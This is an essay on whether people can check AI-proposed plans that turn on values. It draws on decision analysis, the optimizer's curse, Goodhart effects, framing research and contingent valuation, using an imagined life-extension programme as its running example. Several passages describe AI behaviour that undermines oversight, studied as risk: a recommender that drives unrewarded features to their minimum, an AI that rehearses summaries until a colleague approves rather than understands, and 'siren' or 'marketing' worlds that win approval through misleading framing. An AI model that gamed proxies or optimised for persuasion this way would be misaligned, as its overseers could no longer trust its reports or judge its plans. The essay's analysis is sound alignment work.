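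Even a perfect proof checker can't show whether people have written down the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this quickly, but other statements are much longer. In one AI-written proof, of a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of symmetry, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked some of the most important definitions.

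People still had no grasp of why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge was still working to absorb the mathematics, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should be able to share and understand a proof, so that they can believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. That is a reasonable complaint if the purpose of mathematics is insight, but a weak reason to doubt the theorem. Yates notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true. All of them now hold whether or not anyone can follow the proof. Understanding may also come later. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a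 related result.

So people can accept something they don't understand without rubber-stamping it. The mathematicians understood very little of the proof, but they almost fully understood what they were accepting. They would have rejected a faulty proof, because the checkers would have rejected it.

This refutes the idea that people can never check superhuman work, but not Yudkowsky's own argument, which is about plans that act on a partly unknown world. He reacted to the proof by saying that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

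### What would play these parts for a value question?

To accept the long-life programme in the same way, people would need a short statement that they understood and that only an acceptable programme could satisfy. They would also need a way to check the programme against that statement without relying on the system that proposed the programme.

They could have both for parts of the programme. They might require that the treatment kill fewer than one patient in ten thousand, or that anyone who stops within ten years gets their old memory back, as measured by standard tests. Anyone can understand these conditions, and doctors could test them in trials without knowing how the treatment works, but trials are slower and less certain than Lean. The Riemann proof needs only three axioms, while a forecast of the treatment's effects needs a vast number of claims about cells, brains and societies.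 A mechanical checker could confirm that the forecast follows from those claims, but not that the claims are true. A trial would also have to run for more than a century to show what the second century of treatment is like.

The statement is a bigger problem. "Participants will be better off" leaves open what people have to decide. A promise that participants will still love their children seems more definite, but it could cover a case nobody had in mind, as the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem did, because the altered attachment might count as love. This mistake would also be harder to catch. The bad version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so nobody could have proved it, and the failure might have alerted people to the mistake. The loose promise about love is easier to keep than the intended one, so the programme would pass.

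Wentworth makes a similar point about choosing a refrigerator. Suppose an AI gives him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator best serves his long-term values. He couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. A program could confirm every step, but he still wouldn't know whether those assumptions were right. But proof that an option is best may be too high a standard for most rulings. He doesn't need the best refrigerator, and he can still reject one whose noise keeps him awake.

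People could also ask the first participants whether they were glad they had taken part. The question is easy to understand and anyone can count the answers, but the programme changes the people who answer. A programme that made people easier to please could score as well as one that improved their lives, so a marketing world would pass this kind of test.

It would probably help if people wrote down their conditions before seeing the plan, as mathematicians did with the Riemann hypothesis, so that the system could not influence the wording. But mathematicians have known since 1859 what they want someone to prove. People setting conditions for a much longer life would probably think of pain, cost and dementia, but would be much less likely to think of a change in how people become attached to each other, for which they don't yet have a word.

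## Which value questions can be reduced to tradeoffs people can weigh?

People can only set conditions in terms they already understand, so it matters how much of a plan those terms can describe. A *reducible question* is a value question that someone can restate as a tradeoff between things people already understand, leaving out little that matters. The dam is an easy case, since "cheaper electricity for the region, but the loss of two villages and a valley" covers most of what a council needs to know.

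This suggests a thesis about deferral. The strong version says that a system can meaningfully defer to people only on questions that reduce to tradeoffs they can weigh, and that if it asks them about anything else, they will either approve whatever it proposes or guess. A weaker version allows that people can still rule on who should decide the other questions, and within what limits.

Juggins holds a similar view, since his Alice has to follow only the effects on things she recognises. In *What Success Might Look Like*, he illustrates the idea with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in transparent ink. The clients understood what they wanted the lines for, and should have told the expert that. Juggins also imagines a human-led international body that sets strict laws for AI (such as never making a dangerous pathogen)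 and looser guidelines (such as being kind).

### How analysts reduce a decision

Decision analysts have been restating hard choices for decades. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Ralph Keeney complains that people usually list their options before asking what they want. For example, people who write air pollution standards have usually focused on parts per million of each pollutant, but the people affected would talk about health, visibility and jobs if asked.

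Once analysts know what people care about, they choose a measurable *attribute* for each concern and combine the attributes into a single value. The most common formula is a weighted sum:

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + w_M v_M(x_M)

Here xᵢ is what the plan does to attribute i, vᵢ rescales that to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose a council gives electricity a weight of 0.5, homes 0.3 and the valley 0.2. A large dam that rates 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, in that order, is worth 0.61, while a smaller one that rates 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 is worth 0.66. When outcomes are uncertain, analysts use a *multiattribute utility* function instead and average it over the possible outcomes.

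The weighted sum works only if people's preferences about some attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. This is roughly true of the dam. It is probably false of the long-life programme, because extra years are worth more to someone who still cares about the people they will spend them with.

Many people find it hard to state weights. Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa offer a way around this in *Even swaps*, which has people make a few specific trades instead. Bhattacharjya and Kephart, in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps*, illustrate the method with a manager choosing between four job candidates:

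| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (years) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Technical skills (1–5) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Communication (1–5) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| References (1–5) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The manager drops D, because C is at least as good on every row. She also drops B, who beats A by one point on communication but is worse on everything else. A and C communicate equally well, so she can ignore that row. She decides that she would give up at most one year of A's experience to raise A's technical score from 3 to 4. An imaginary version of A with five years' experience and a technical score of 4 is therefore as attractive to her as A. That version is at least as good as C on every row, so she hires A, without having to say how much experience matters in general.

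Some swaps are impossible, for example if even losing all six years of experience would not offset one more point of technical skill. Bhattacharjya and Kephart prove that the manager can then always make the reverse trade, by cutting A's experience to C's level and asking how much extra skill would make up for it. But the proof assumes a weighted sum, in which everything can be traded for everything else at some rate. People who would not trade their daughter's affection for any number of years, or who find two careers too different to rank, don't fit this model.

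Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to recognise incommensurable options. If so, an agent might reduce a question to familiar attributes and compute an answer without recognising that it should have asked people.

### How much can a bad summary cost?

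A reduction is a kind of summary, and it will rarely be perfect. Let V be a plan's true value and S its value according to the summary, and suppose the two never differ by more than e. People choose plan A because it has the best summary, but plan B is really the best. Then

V(B) ≤ S(B) + e ≤ S(A) + e ≤ V(A) + 2e

so choosing by summary costs them at most 2e. If plans are worth between 0 and 100 points and no summary is off by more than 3, people lose at most 6. This holds however many plans there are and whoever picked them, so even a siren world could do little damage if the summaries were this good. The difficulty is that e has to cover the worst error on any plan the system might propose, which could be far larger than the typical error.

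Errors that are usually small can still cause problems when a system searches for the plan that looks best. Suppose plans' values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each plan's summary adds an independent random error with the same distribution. The plans' apparent values then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking of 1,000 plans appears to be worth 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6, on average. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of this, and the plan is actually worth about 2.3.

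| Plans compared | Winner's apparent value | Winner's true value | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

People still do much better with the winner than with a random plan, which is worth 0 on average. They go wrong if they treat 4.6 as the winner's true value. If going ahead has a downside of 3, the winner of 1,000 plans looks worthwhile, but choosing it leaves them 0.7 worse off on average.

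*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this disappointment is to be expected even when the estimates are right on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours the ones that are too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that with only three equally good options, the chosen one can be expected to fall short of its estimate by about 85% of the standard deviation of the estimates, and with thirty, by about twice the standard deviation. Bidders at auctions have the same problem. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

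Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount each estimate according to how unreliable it is. In the example, this halves every apparent value, which gives the right expectation for the winner but doesn't change which plan wins. Discounting can change the winner if some summaries are less reliable than others. A familiar plan that appears to be worth 4, with an error of standard deviation 1, is discounted to about 2, while a strange plan that appears to be worth 6, with an error of standard deviation 3, is discounted to about 0.6. People should therefore be more sceptical of strange plans, but they are also least likely to know how big the errors are for those plans.

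Bell-curve errors are a fairly mild case, because the winner's true value keeps rising as the search gets longer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes simulations with up to 65,536 options and various error distributions, some of which produce extreme values much more often. With the most extreme of these, the Lévy distribution, the winner's true value never rose significantly above zero, because the system was in effect just finding the largest error. In practice, true quality can also peak and then fall as an AI system selects harder for a high score. Bell-curve errors cannot explain such a fall, as *Decision System Engineering* points out, but missing attributes can.

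### What happens to the attributes nobody mentions?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommender whose designer cares about four features but rewards it for only two, revenue and engagement quality. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, variety and community well-being start at 6.4 each, and none can fall below zero. The four features then add up to 18.8. As the recommender raises revenue and engagement evenly at the expense of the other two, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when variety and well-being reach zero.

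The robot's score rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1. Someone who saw only revenue and engagement, and assumed nothing else had changed, would estimate the final total at about 27, almost twice the true value. The robot's optimisation raises the summary error e from zero to 12.8.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot ever settles into a final state, every feature left out of its objective will be at its minimum. While any of those features is above its minimum, the robot can always cut it a little more and use the freed resources for a feature the objective includes.

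They also show that this can't happen if the robot has to hold the other features constant, because any gain in the robot's score is then a real gain. It is even better if people pick the two features they currently gain most and least from, per unit of resources, and have the robot trade only those two before they pick a new pair. In the example, the robot would trade variety for revenue until both reached 5, then well-being for engagement until both reached 5, and stop at the best possible total of 20.

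This closely resembles making even swaps, because people weigh two things at a time while everything else stays the same. That is encouraging for reducing value questions to tradeoffs, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of features.

People may not notice when a summary leaves out something they care about, because they often fail to think of their own objectives unprompted. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list everything relevant to choosing a business school, a decision the students had already made, and then showed them a list of 28 possible objectives. Among the 62 students who completed the task correctly, the average student marked 13.6 objectives as relevant but had thought of only 6 of these beforehand. Some of that gap may exist only because ticking boxes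 is easy. But 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first.

The students recognised these objectives as soon as they read them, so a good checklist would help a lot with decisions like theirs, but less with an attribute that nobody can describe.

### The pointers problem

Even a complete list of attributes doesn't settle what each attribute refers to. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a remote country. He would care about this a great deal, but he probably wouldn't notice it in the pictures. He would notice if they included news coverage of mass graves, so an AI that learned from his rankings might conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

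Wentworth cares about what is happening in the world, and pictures matter to him only as evidence of it. He wants strangers to be happy, even those he will never meet, and no picture can show for certain that a smile is genuine. He values things like people, trees and happiness, not the exact arrangement of molecules. These things belong to his own model of the world, and he infers them from what he sees and hears.

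The AI could describe its possible actions instead of showing pictures. That would work if people could foresee everything an action would do, had an accurate model of the world, and could fit the action into that model. Wentworth notes that even the idea of genetic engineering might not have fitted premodern thinkers' model of the world.

Some things people value may not exist. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, an AI that adopts their model of the world will make bad predictions, but if it uses its own model, it will find no ghosts to make happy. The long-life programme could create a similar problem for an ordinary concept such as missing someone. People who remember and love differently might have several states that partly resemble missing someone, but none that clearly deserves the name.

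The researcher from whom Wentworth borrowed the term "pointers problem" replied that people have plenty of experience revising their view of the world after valuing something that turned out not to be real. On this view, an AI should learn how people would *want* it to handle such cases rather than impose its own translation. That seems right, but it gives people another value question to answer, because they would have to decide which of the new states, if any, should count as missing someone.

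### When is a reduction faithful?

These problems suggest four conditions for a reduction that people can safely rule on:

- The plan would really affect each attribute in the way people are told.
- No missing attribute is important enough to change the verdict.
- People have the concepts they need to understand the attributes.
- People would give the same answer if they heard another fair description of the same plan.

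The dam can meet all four conditions. Engineers can check the forecasts, residents can add anything the council forgot, and everyone knows what a village is. Someone who opposes the dam when told about flooded homes will probably still oppose it when told about displaced families.

The familiar parts of the long-life programme, such as its death rate and price, can also meet these conditions. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say attributes should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The death rate does well on all five, but "still loves their children" is ambiguous.

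People lack a concept for the new form of attachment, which causes the other conditions to fail too. If the system leaves attachment out of its summary, it omits something that could easily change the verdict. If it includes a phrase such as "loves more widely", people will understand the phrase but may imagine the wrong thing, so the mapping isn't truthful either. Their answers will probably also depend on the wording, since "loves more widely" and "is less devoted to any one person" could describe the same change.

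Unstable answers are a problem even for familiar choices. *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) found that the order in which people made their even swaps systematically affected what they chose. Each swap was slightly biased, partly because people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and the biases added up. The paper suggests procedures for cancelling them out. These should help the manager with her four candidates, because she has a settled preference that the biases would otherwise distort. It is much less clear that anyone has a settled preference about the new attachments.

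People could avoid some of this by asking for a version of the treatment that leaves memory and attachment as they are, even if it adds only forty years. This applies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's idea of holding everything else constant. It is also much easier, because people would only need to detect a change in attachment, not judge whether it was good, though detecting a slow change might still be hard. But if the new attachments would have been a great improvement, people would miss out on them.

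### Who chooses the attributes?

Whoever writes the summary can strongly influence the ruling. The MBA students adopted more objectives from the researchers' list than they had come up with themselves. This probably helped them, but a company promoting the long-life programme could list twelve real benefits and only two real risks.

People tend to give an objective more weight when it is split into more detailed parts, as Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests this happens because people start by giving every item equal weight and then adjust too little.

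Suppose a councillor wants the valley to count for 20% of the decision about the dam, but starts by giving every item on the list equal weight and adjusts only halfway towards the weight she wants. If the list is "electricity, cost, valley", the valley starts at 33% and ends at 27%. If the list is "electricity, cost, homes, farmland, wildlife", the valley accounts for three of the five items, so it starts at 60% and ends at 40%. Both lists are accurate and cover the same things. An analyst who knows about this bias can correct for it, but one who wants to stop the dam can exploit it by choosing the longer list.

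A list can also change what people want. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where an institution or technology gives people a simplified, usually numerical version of their values, which then replaces the original. 99% Invisible's *The Score* gives the example of someone who starts walking for their health and ends up chasing ten thousand steps. If a system described every plan by the same six attributes for years, people might gradually stop caring about anything else. Their rulings would then match the summaries, and the reduction would look faithful even if it had left out things they used to care about.

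*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI in government, warns of "values laundering", where a system settles a value question while appearing neutral. For the most contested decisions, it recommends that AI lay out the tradeoffs, identify who wins and loses under each policy, and leave the choice to democratic institutions. That is better than letting the system decide, but identifying winners and losers already requires a view of what counts as a loss.

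In Juggins's story, the AI that briefs the head of the company first tests its demonstrations on a human colleague and revises them, while AIs from another firm check its work. The outside checks are a safeguard. The rehearsals are useful if the AI revises until its colleague understands, but if it revises until the colleague approves, it is searching for the most persuasive summary. Having several groups with opposing interests write separate summaries would be safer. If people ruled differently depending on which summary they read, that would be good evidence that the reduction had failed.

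### Is the thesis right?

The strong form goes too far, because people can rule soundly on a plan even if they can't understand much of its value. Suppose a plan's value is the sum of a familiar part F and an unfamiliar part N, and people have good reason to think that N lies between −n and +n. They can then correctly refuse any plan with F below −n and approve any plan with F above +n, without understanding N. If the long-life treatment killed a third of the people who took it, almost nobody would need to hear about the new attachments before refusing. So a reduction has to preserve the right verdict, but it doesn't always have to preserve most of the value.

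This doesn't help much with the programme as the system proposes it. Two extra centuries of healthy life make F very large. But for many people attachment is most of what makes a long life worth having, so N could be just as large, whether positive or negative.

A different objection is that the thesis treats a ruling as a measurement, which is worthless unless it is accurate. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that communities partly decide what they care about by deliberating, rather than discovering values that are already fixed. Even if an AI could predict the outcome perfectly, letting it choose would bypass that process. This is a good reason to keep asking people about reducible questions that an AI could answer for them. It is a weaker reason to ask them about irreducible ones, because by the same paper's standard, people should endorse what they adopt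 "for reasons they can state". Nobody can yet state a reason for or against the new attachments beyond liking or disliking how they sound.

The weaker form is more plausible, but it still requires reduction. A limit works only if people can tell when someone has broken it, which is much easier for a death rate than for damage to people's ability to love. Choosing who decides is easier, because people are used to weighing expertise against conflicts of interest, or speed against the chance to appeal. They would normally also check each candidate's record, but a good record on dams is little evidence of how well a system would judge a new form of attachment.

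## Do people hold values about stakes far outside their experience?

Restating a question as familiar tradeoffs helps people only if they already have values that bear on the question. Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about how often people lack such values, mostly using surveys about things nobody can buy, such as clean lakes and the survival of wild birds.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out the range of positions on this question in a 1991 paper, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* On one view, people have *articulated values*, so they already know what they want on almost any question and a researcher only has to ask clearly. On the opposite view, people have a few *basic values*, such as wanting to be healthy, and have to work out an answer to each new question from these. On a view between the two, people have stable opinions about parts of a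 question, which give them a good start on an answer.

If people have articulated values, the main danger is that they misunderstand the question, which better wording can fix. If they have only basic values, they may understand the question and still draw the wrong conclusion from what they care about. They need time and help, and the help may influence their answer.

Fischhoff thought people were most likely to have articulated values about things that are familiar, that affect them personally, that others discuss in public, and that have few and certain consequences. The dam meets these criteria fairly well, at least for people who live nearby. The long-life programme would affect people personally, but it meets almost none of the other criteria.

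### Answers that depend on the question

In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4, and the riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16. Of 173 students, 127 set a higher selling price for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The usual explanation is that people think about the odds when choosing and about the dollar amounts when setting a price.

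The bets were simple, so the students probably understood them, but they had no single ranking that both questions could reveal. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering. *Measuring labile values* ("labile" means easily changed) argues that the method of questioning may be a major influence on the values of people who don't have well-formed ones. Slovic and his colleagues have compared the questioner to an architect rather than an archaeologist. On this view, an AI system that asks people for a ruling helps build that ruling, even if it isn't trying to influence them.

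The best-known example of this kind is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In it, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and officials must choose between two programmes. One group of students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first, although the programmes were the same. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other wording.

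The result has held up fairly well. In 2014 a project called Many Labs repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

David Mandel suggested that this effect arises because people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". If they also read "400 will die" as "at least 400", the two descriptions are not equivalent, and it is reasonable to answer them differently. When he added "exactly", the effect disappeared. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson also added "exactly" but still found a large effect, so misreading is probably not the whole explanation.

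Framing effects are a problem even for questions about something as familiar as death. But someone who sees both versions of the disease problem can notice the conflict and ask which answer fits their views about saving lives. Someone ruling on the new attachments may have no existing views to compare their answers with.

### A hundred times as many birds

Economists need to value things that have no price, partly so that courts can decide what polluters owe. Carson (2012) points out in *Contingent Valuation* that a person may be willing to pay to protect a wilderness they will never visit, and their purchases generally won't reveal this. In contingent valuation, researchers describe a hypothetical programme and ask people what they would pay for it.

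If people have definite values about such things, they should usually pay more to prevent more harm. The most famous test of this followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked 1,205 people in two Georgia shopping malls what they would pay, through higher prices, to cover waste-oil ponds with wire nets so that migrating birds would not die in them. Each person read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. After the researchers had removed protests, extreme answers and missing answers (29% of the total), the results were:

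| Birds saved | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The answers varied a lot within each group, so the $8 difference between the smallest and largest programmes has a margin of error of about $29. The true difference could be as high as $37, but even then people would be paying less than 50% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

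Exxon paid for the study and expected to face a large damages claim based on surveys like this one. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test, and that the result surprised him.

Kahneman proposed that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on how the picture makes them feel. With Jack Knetsch, he also argued that people are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. On either account, the number of birds hardly affects the answer, so a ruling made this way would take almost no account of the size of the harm.

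### What contingent valuation specialists reply

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, gives the main defence. The questionnaires also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who thought in percentages would have seen three small numbers. The researchers also used a short form that shoppers filled in alone, which may not have encouraged careful thought. Carson still concedes that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

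A smaller study repeated the bird questions with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The original analysis found no significant effect of the number of birds. Carson reanalysed the data, taking the order of the three numbers into account, and found a significant effect. But his equation implies that people would pay only about twice as much to save a hundred times as many birds.

Carson also lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups of people paid significantly more for more of something. When people don't pay more, they sometimes have a sensible reason. People in one survey valued preserving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than preserving 75% of them, probably because they did not believe that anyone could preserve them all.

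In another survey, about Mono Lake in California, people valued a first rise in the water level highly and a second rise even more highly. They valued a third rise much less, because it would topple many of the lake's famous rock towers. They had clearly paid attention to what the water would do, not just assumed that more is better.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, found that 49% of studies from 1987 to 2001 failed a test of this kind, as did 59% of studies from 2001 to 2016. For 21 studies they could also calculate an *elasticity*, which is roughly the percentage rise in payment for each 1% rise in the amount of the good. It was below 0.1 in nine studies and above 0.5 in only three. At an elasticity of 0.1, people pay about 1.6 times as much for a hundred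 times the amount of the good, and at 0.5 they pay ten times as much.

There is no agreed figure for what the elasticity should be. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, list 13 explanations for low sensitivity, several of which are compatible with people having good values. One is that each extra amount matters less than the one before. In a study of land for giant pandas, people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for another hectare after 200. In Lopes and Kipperberg's survey about oil spills in Arctic Norway, people would pay an average of 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one. The answers became more sensitive to spill size once the analysis allowed for how likely people thought the programme was to work.

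People seem to have some values about things they will never see, but these are often too vague to distinguish a large harm from a much larger one. According to the OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, the economist Jerry Hausman goes further, arguing that respondents "invent their answers on the fly" and that having no number is better than having one from a survey. He would rely on experts instead. The chapter replies that some of the same anomalies appear when people spend real money, so they aren't just a fault of surveys. That helps defend contingent valuation as a method, but it is a problem for rulings, because raising the stakes may not make people's answers much more consistent.

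### Would it help to show people more?

People are usually more consistent when they can compare options. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, asked each participant what they would pay to protect 20% and 50% of the Amazon rainforest. The elasticity was almost 0.6, which implies they would pay about 70% more for two and a half times as much forest. This was an easier test than the bird test because everyone saw both amounts.

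Half of the participants had explored the forest in virtual reality, in a room heated to 32°C that smelled of rain and wet soil. The others watched a video on an iPad. Their answers were about equally sensitive to the amount of forest, with elasticities of 0.588 and 0.576. A more vivid experience therefore added little on average. (No group read only a text, so the experiment can't show whether the video helped.)

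People's comparisons can be consistent even when an arbitrary starting point has shaped the values they compare. In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly all of them ranked similar products sensibly, offering more for the keyboard than for a trackball.

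A system could therefore show people a forty-year and a two-hundred-year version of the long-life programme side by side, and would probably get more orderly answers. Those answers might correctly reflect that the second version changes people more, but they would be weaker evidence about whether either version is better than no treatment.

### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that even someone who reasons perfectly can't judge the value of some experiences before having them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines having the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful, but that a human can't possibly understand what it is like.

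Becoming a vampire is *epistemically* transformative, because it teaches people something they could not learn any other way. Tasting a new fruit does this too, but little depends on it. Becoming a vampire is also *personally* transformative, because it changes what people care about most. Paul thinks having a first child is often both.

Paul's argument is about decisions that people make by imagining how their lives would go. To choose rationally this way, they have to judge how good each outcome would be for them. They can't do this if an outcome's value depends on what it is like and they can't know what it is like. If the experience will also change their preferences, they don't know whether to go by their current preferences or their later ones. Paul suggests that people can still choose an experience to find out what it is like and who they will become.

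Richard Pettigrew replies that people can treat their own future values as another thing they are uncertain about. If someone thinks parenthood has a 60% chance of being worth +50 to them and a 40% chance of being worth −50, they can give it an expected value of +10 without knowing what it is like. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn a lot about an experience from others who have had it. Elizabeth Barnes points out that someone can reasonably refuse to be transformed because of what they value now, whatever the new life would feel like.

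Harman's and Pettigrew's replies work well for parenthood, which billions of people have experienced and many have described, but less well for the long-life programme. Nobody has taken the treatment, so there is no testimony yet and little basis for a figure such as 60%. Any later testimony would come from people the treatment had changed.

Even perfect foresight would not settle whose preferences should count. Suppose someone's present self rates the altered life at −10 and their altered self would rate it at +30. Pettigrew handles such conflicts by taking a weighted average of the different selves' values. The treatment then has a positive value if the altered self gets more than a quarter of the weight, but choosing the weight is itself a value question.

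Barnes's reply holds up better. A woman who wants to keep loving her husband as she does now has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on imagining the alternative. Paul's suggestion could justify volunteering out of curiosity, but it is a poor reason for ruling in favour of a programme that would also affect people who don't share that curiosity.

### Do human values extend to new situations?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gives a more general reason for doubt. AI models often do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on others. People can also design *adversarial examples*, such as a photograph with tiny changes that make a model mistake a panda for a gibbon. Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of similar weaknesses. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could put people in situations so new that their value judgments would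 be practically random. If it searched for whatever people liked most, it could end up searching for the flaws in their values.

In Dai's scenario, people could see the future accurately and their attraction to it would still be a mistake, as with a much more powerful gambling addiction. In Stuart Armstrong's marketing worlds, by contrast, people approve a future because they are mistaken about what it contains.

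One difficulty is saying what makes it a mistake. A model that labels a panda as something else is wrong because the animal is a panda, but there may be no independent fact about what a person should like. For the gambler, the wish to stop provides a standard. It is less clear what would provide one for the new attachments if the altered people thought carefully about them and were glad to have them.

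Another reply is that people can reason as well as react. Someone who finds organ transplants disgusting can still work out that they save lives, and human reasoning has worked in conditions very different from those in which it evolved. Dai accepts that reasoning helps, but notes that it takes time, that some people reason much better than others, and that a capable AI might produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

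de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the most direct argument on the other side. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that this person would not want a scorpion in their bedroom tonight. He can infer this because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health. In the same way, people can be sure that they would hate a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Their values have a structure that generates new values from old ones.

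In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes

where r(o) is the value that o has in itself. The impact on each other outcome is how much o changes its probability, multiplied by how much the person cares whether it happens. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 points to someone, and they believe a vaccine will cut their risk from 20% to 5%. If they don't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccine is worth 15 points to them.

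This fits Fischhoff's basic values quite well. People might give unstable answers in surveys because they do the calculation badly, even though what they care about is stable. An AI could perhaps do the calculation better, but only if the person's beliefs are true. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely think it is harmless.

The formula covers much of the long-life programme. People already care about avoiding dementia and seeing their grandchildren grow up, so they have values about a treatment that affects these things, even if they have never considered it. The formula can also cover some effects of the new attachments, for example if they made people less lonely.

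But the formula takes r(o) as given. If the new attachments are good or bad in themselves, independently of anything people already value, we can't infer that from existing values. A system that used this structure could answer many questions without asking anyone. It would mainly need human input on r(o), where people's answers are likely to be least reliable.

De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can have values about things they have never thought of. This definition gives a clear answer for a scorpion in the bedroom but at least two answers for the long-life programme, because a person who watched someone else's attachments change might judge the result very differently from a person whose own attachments had changed.

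## Do patients understand what they consent to, and is their consent valid if not?

Patients regularly agree to things they can't fully understand, such as a brain operation or an untested drug. Medicine handles this through *informed consent*, the permission a competent person gives after being told the relevant information. Researchers have measured for decades how much of that information patients understand, and philosophers disagree about whether the permission is valid when patients understand very little.

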